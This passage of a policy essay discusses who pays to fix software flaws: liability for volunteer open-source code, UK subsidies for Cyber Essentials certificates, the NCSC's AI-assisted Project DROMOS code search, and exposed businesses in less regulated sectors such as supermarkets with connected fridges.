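Lighter duties protect the volunteers from fines but don't fix the flaws in their code. A company that sells a product containing that code becomes responsible for it and so has a reason to pay for repairs. But it could also send the volunteers raw scan results and wait for them to fix the flaws, as some people who find flaws already do.

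Governments can also pay part of the cost. In November the UK announced a £2.4 million fund that takes 75 per cent off the price of a first certificate in Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic protections. At an average subsidy of £300, the fund would cover 8,000 organisations, while the UK has more than five million small businesses. The NCSC's Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to search government code, found hundreds of potential flaws in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The same service would help hospitals or water companies more than a deadline would, provided someone also fixed the flaws.

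Regulation also misses some of the businesses most at risk. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone says in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors. When the NCSC launched its review, its leaders answered several questions about fridges because attackers had recently targeted internet-connected ones in supermarkets. A supermarket can't repair the software in its fridges, but it can disconnect or replace them. It bears the cost of either unless the law makes the manufacturer pay.
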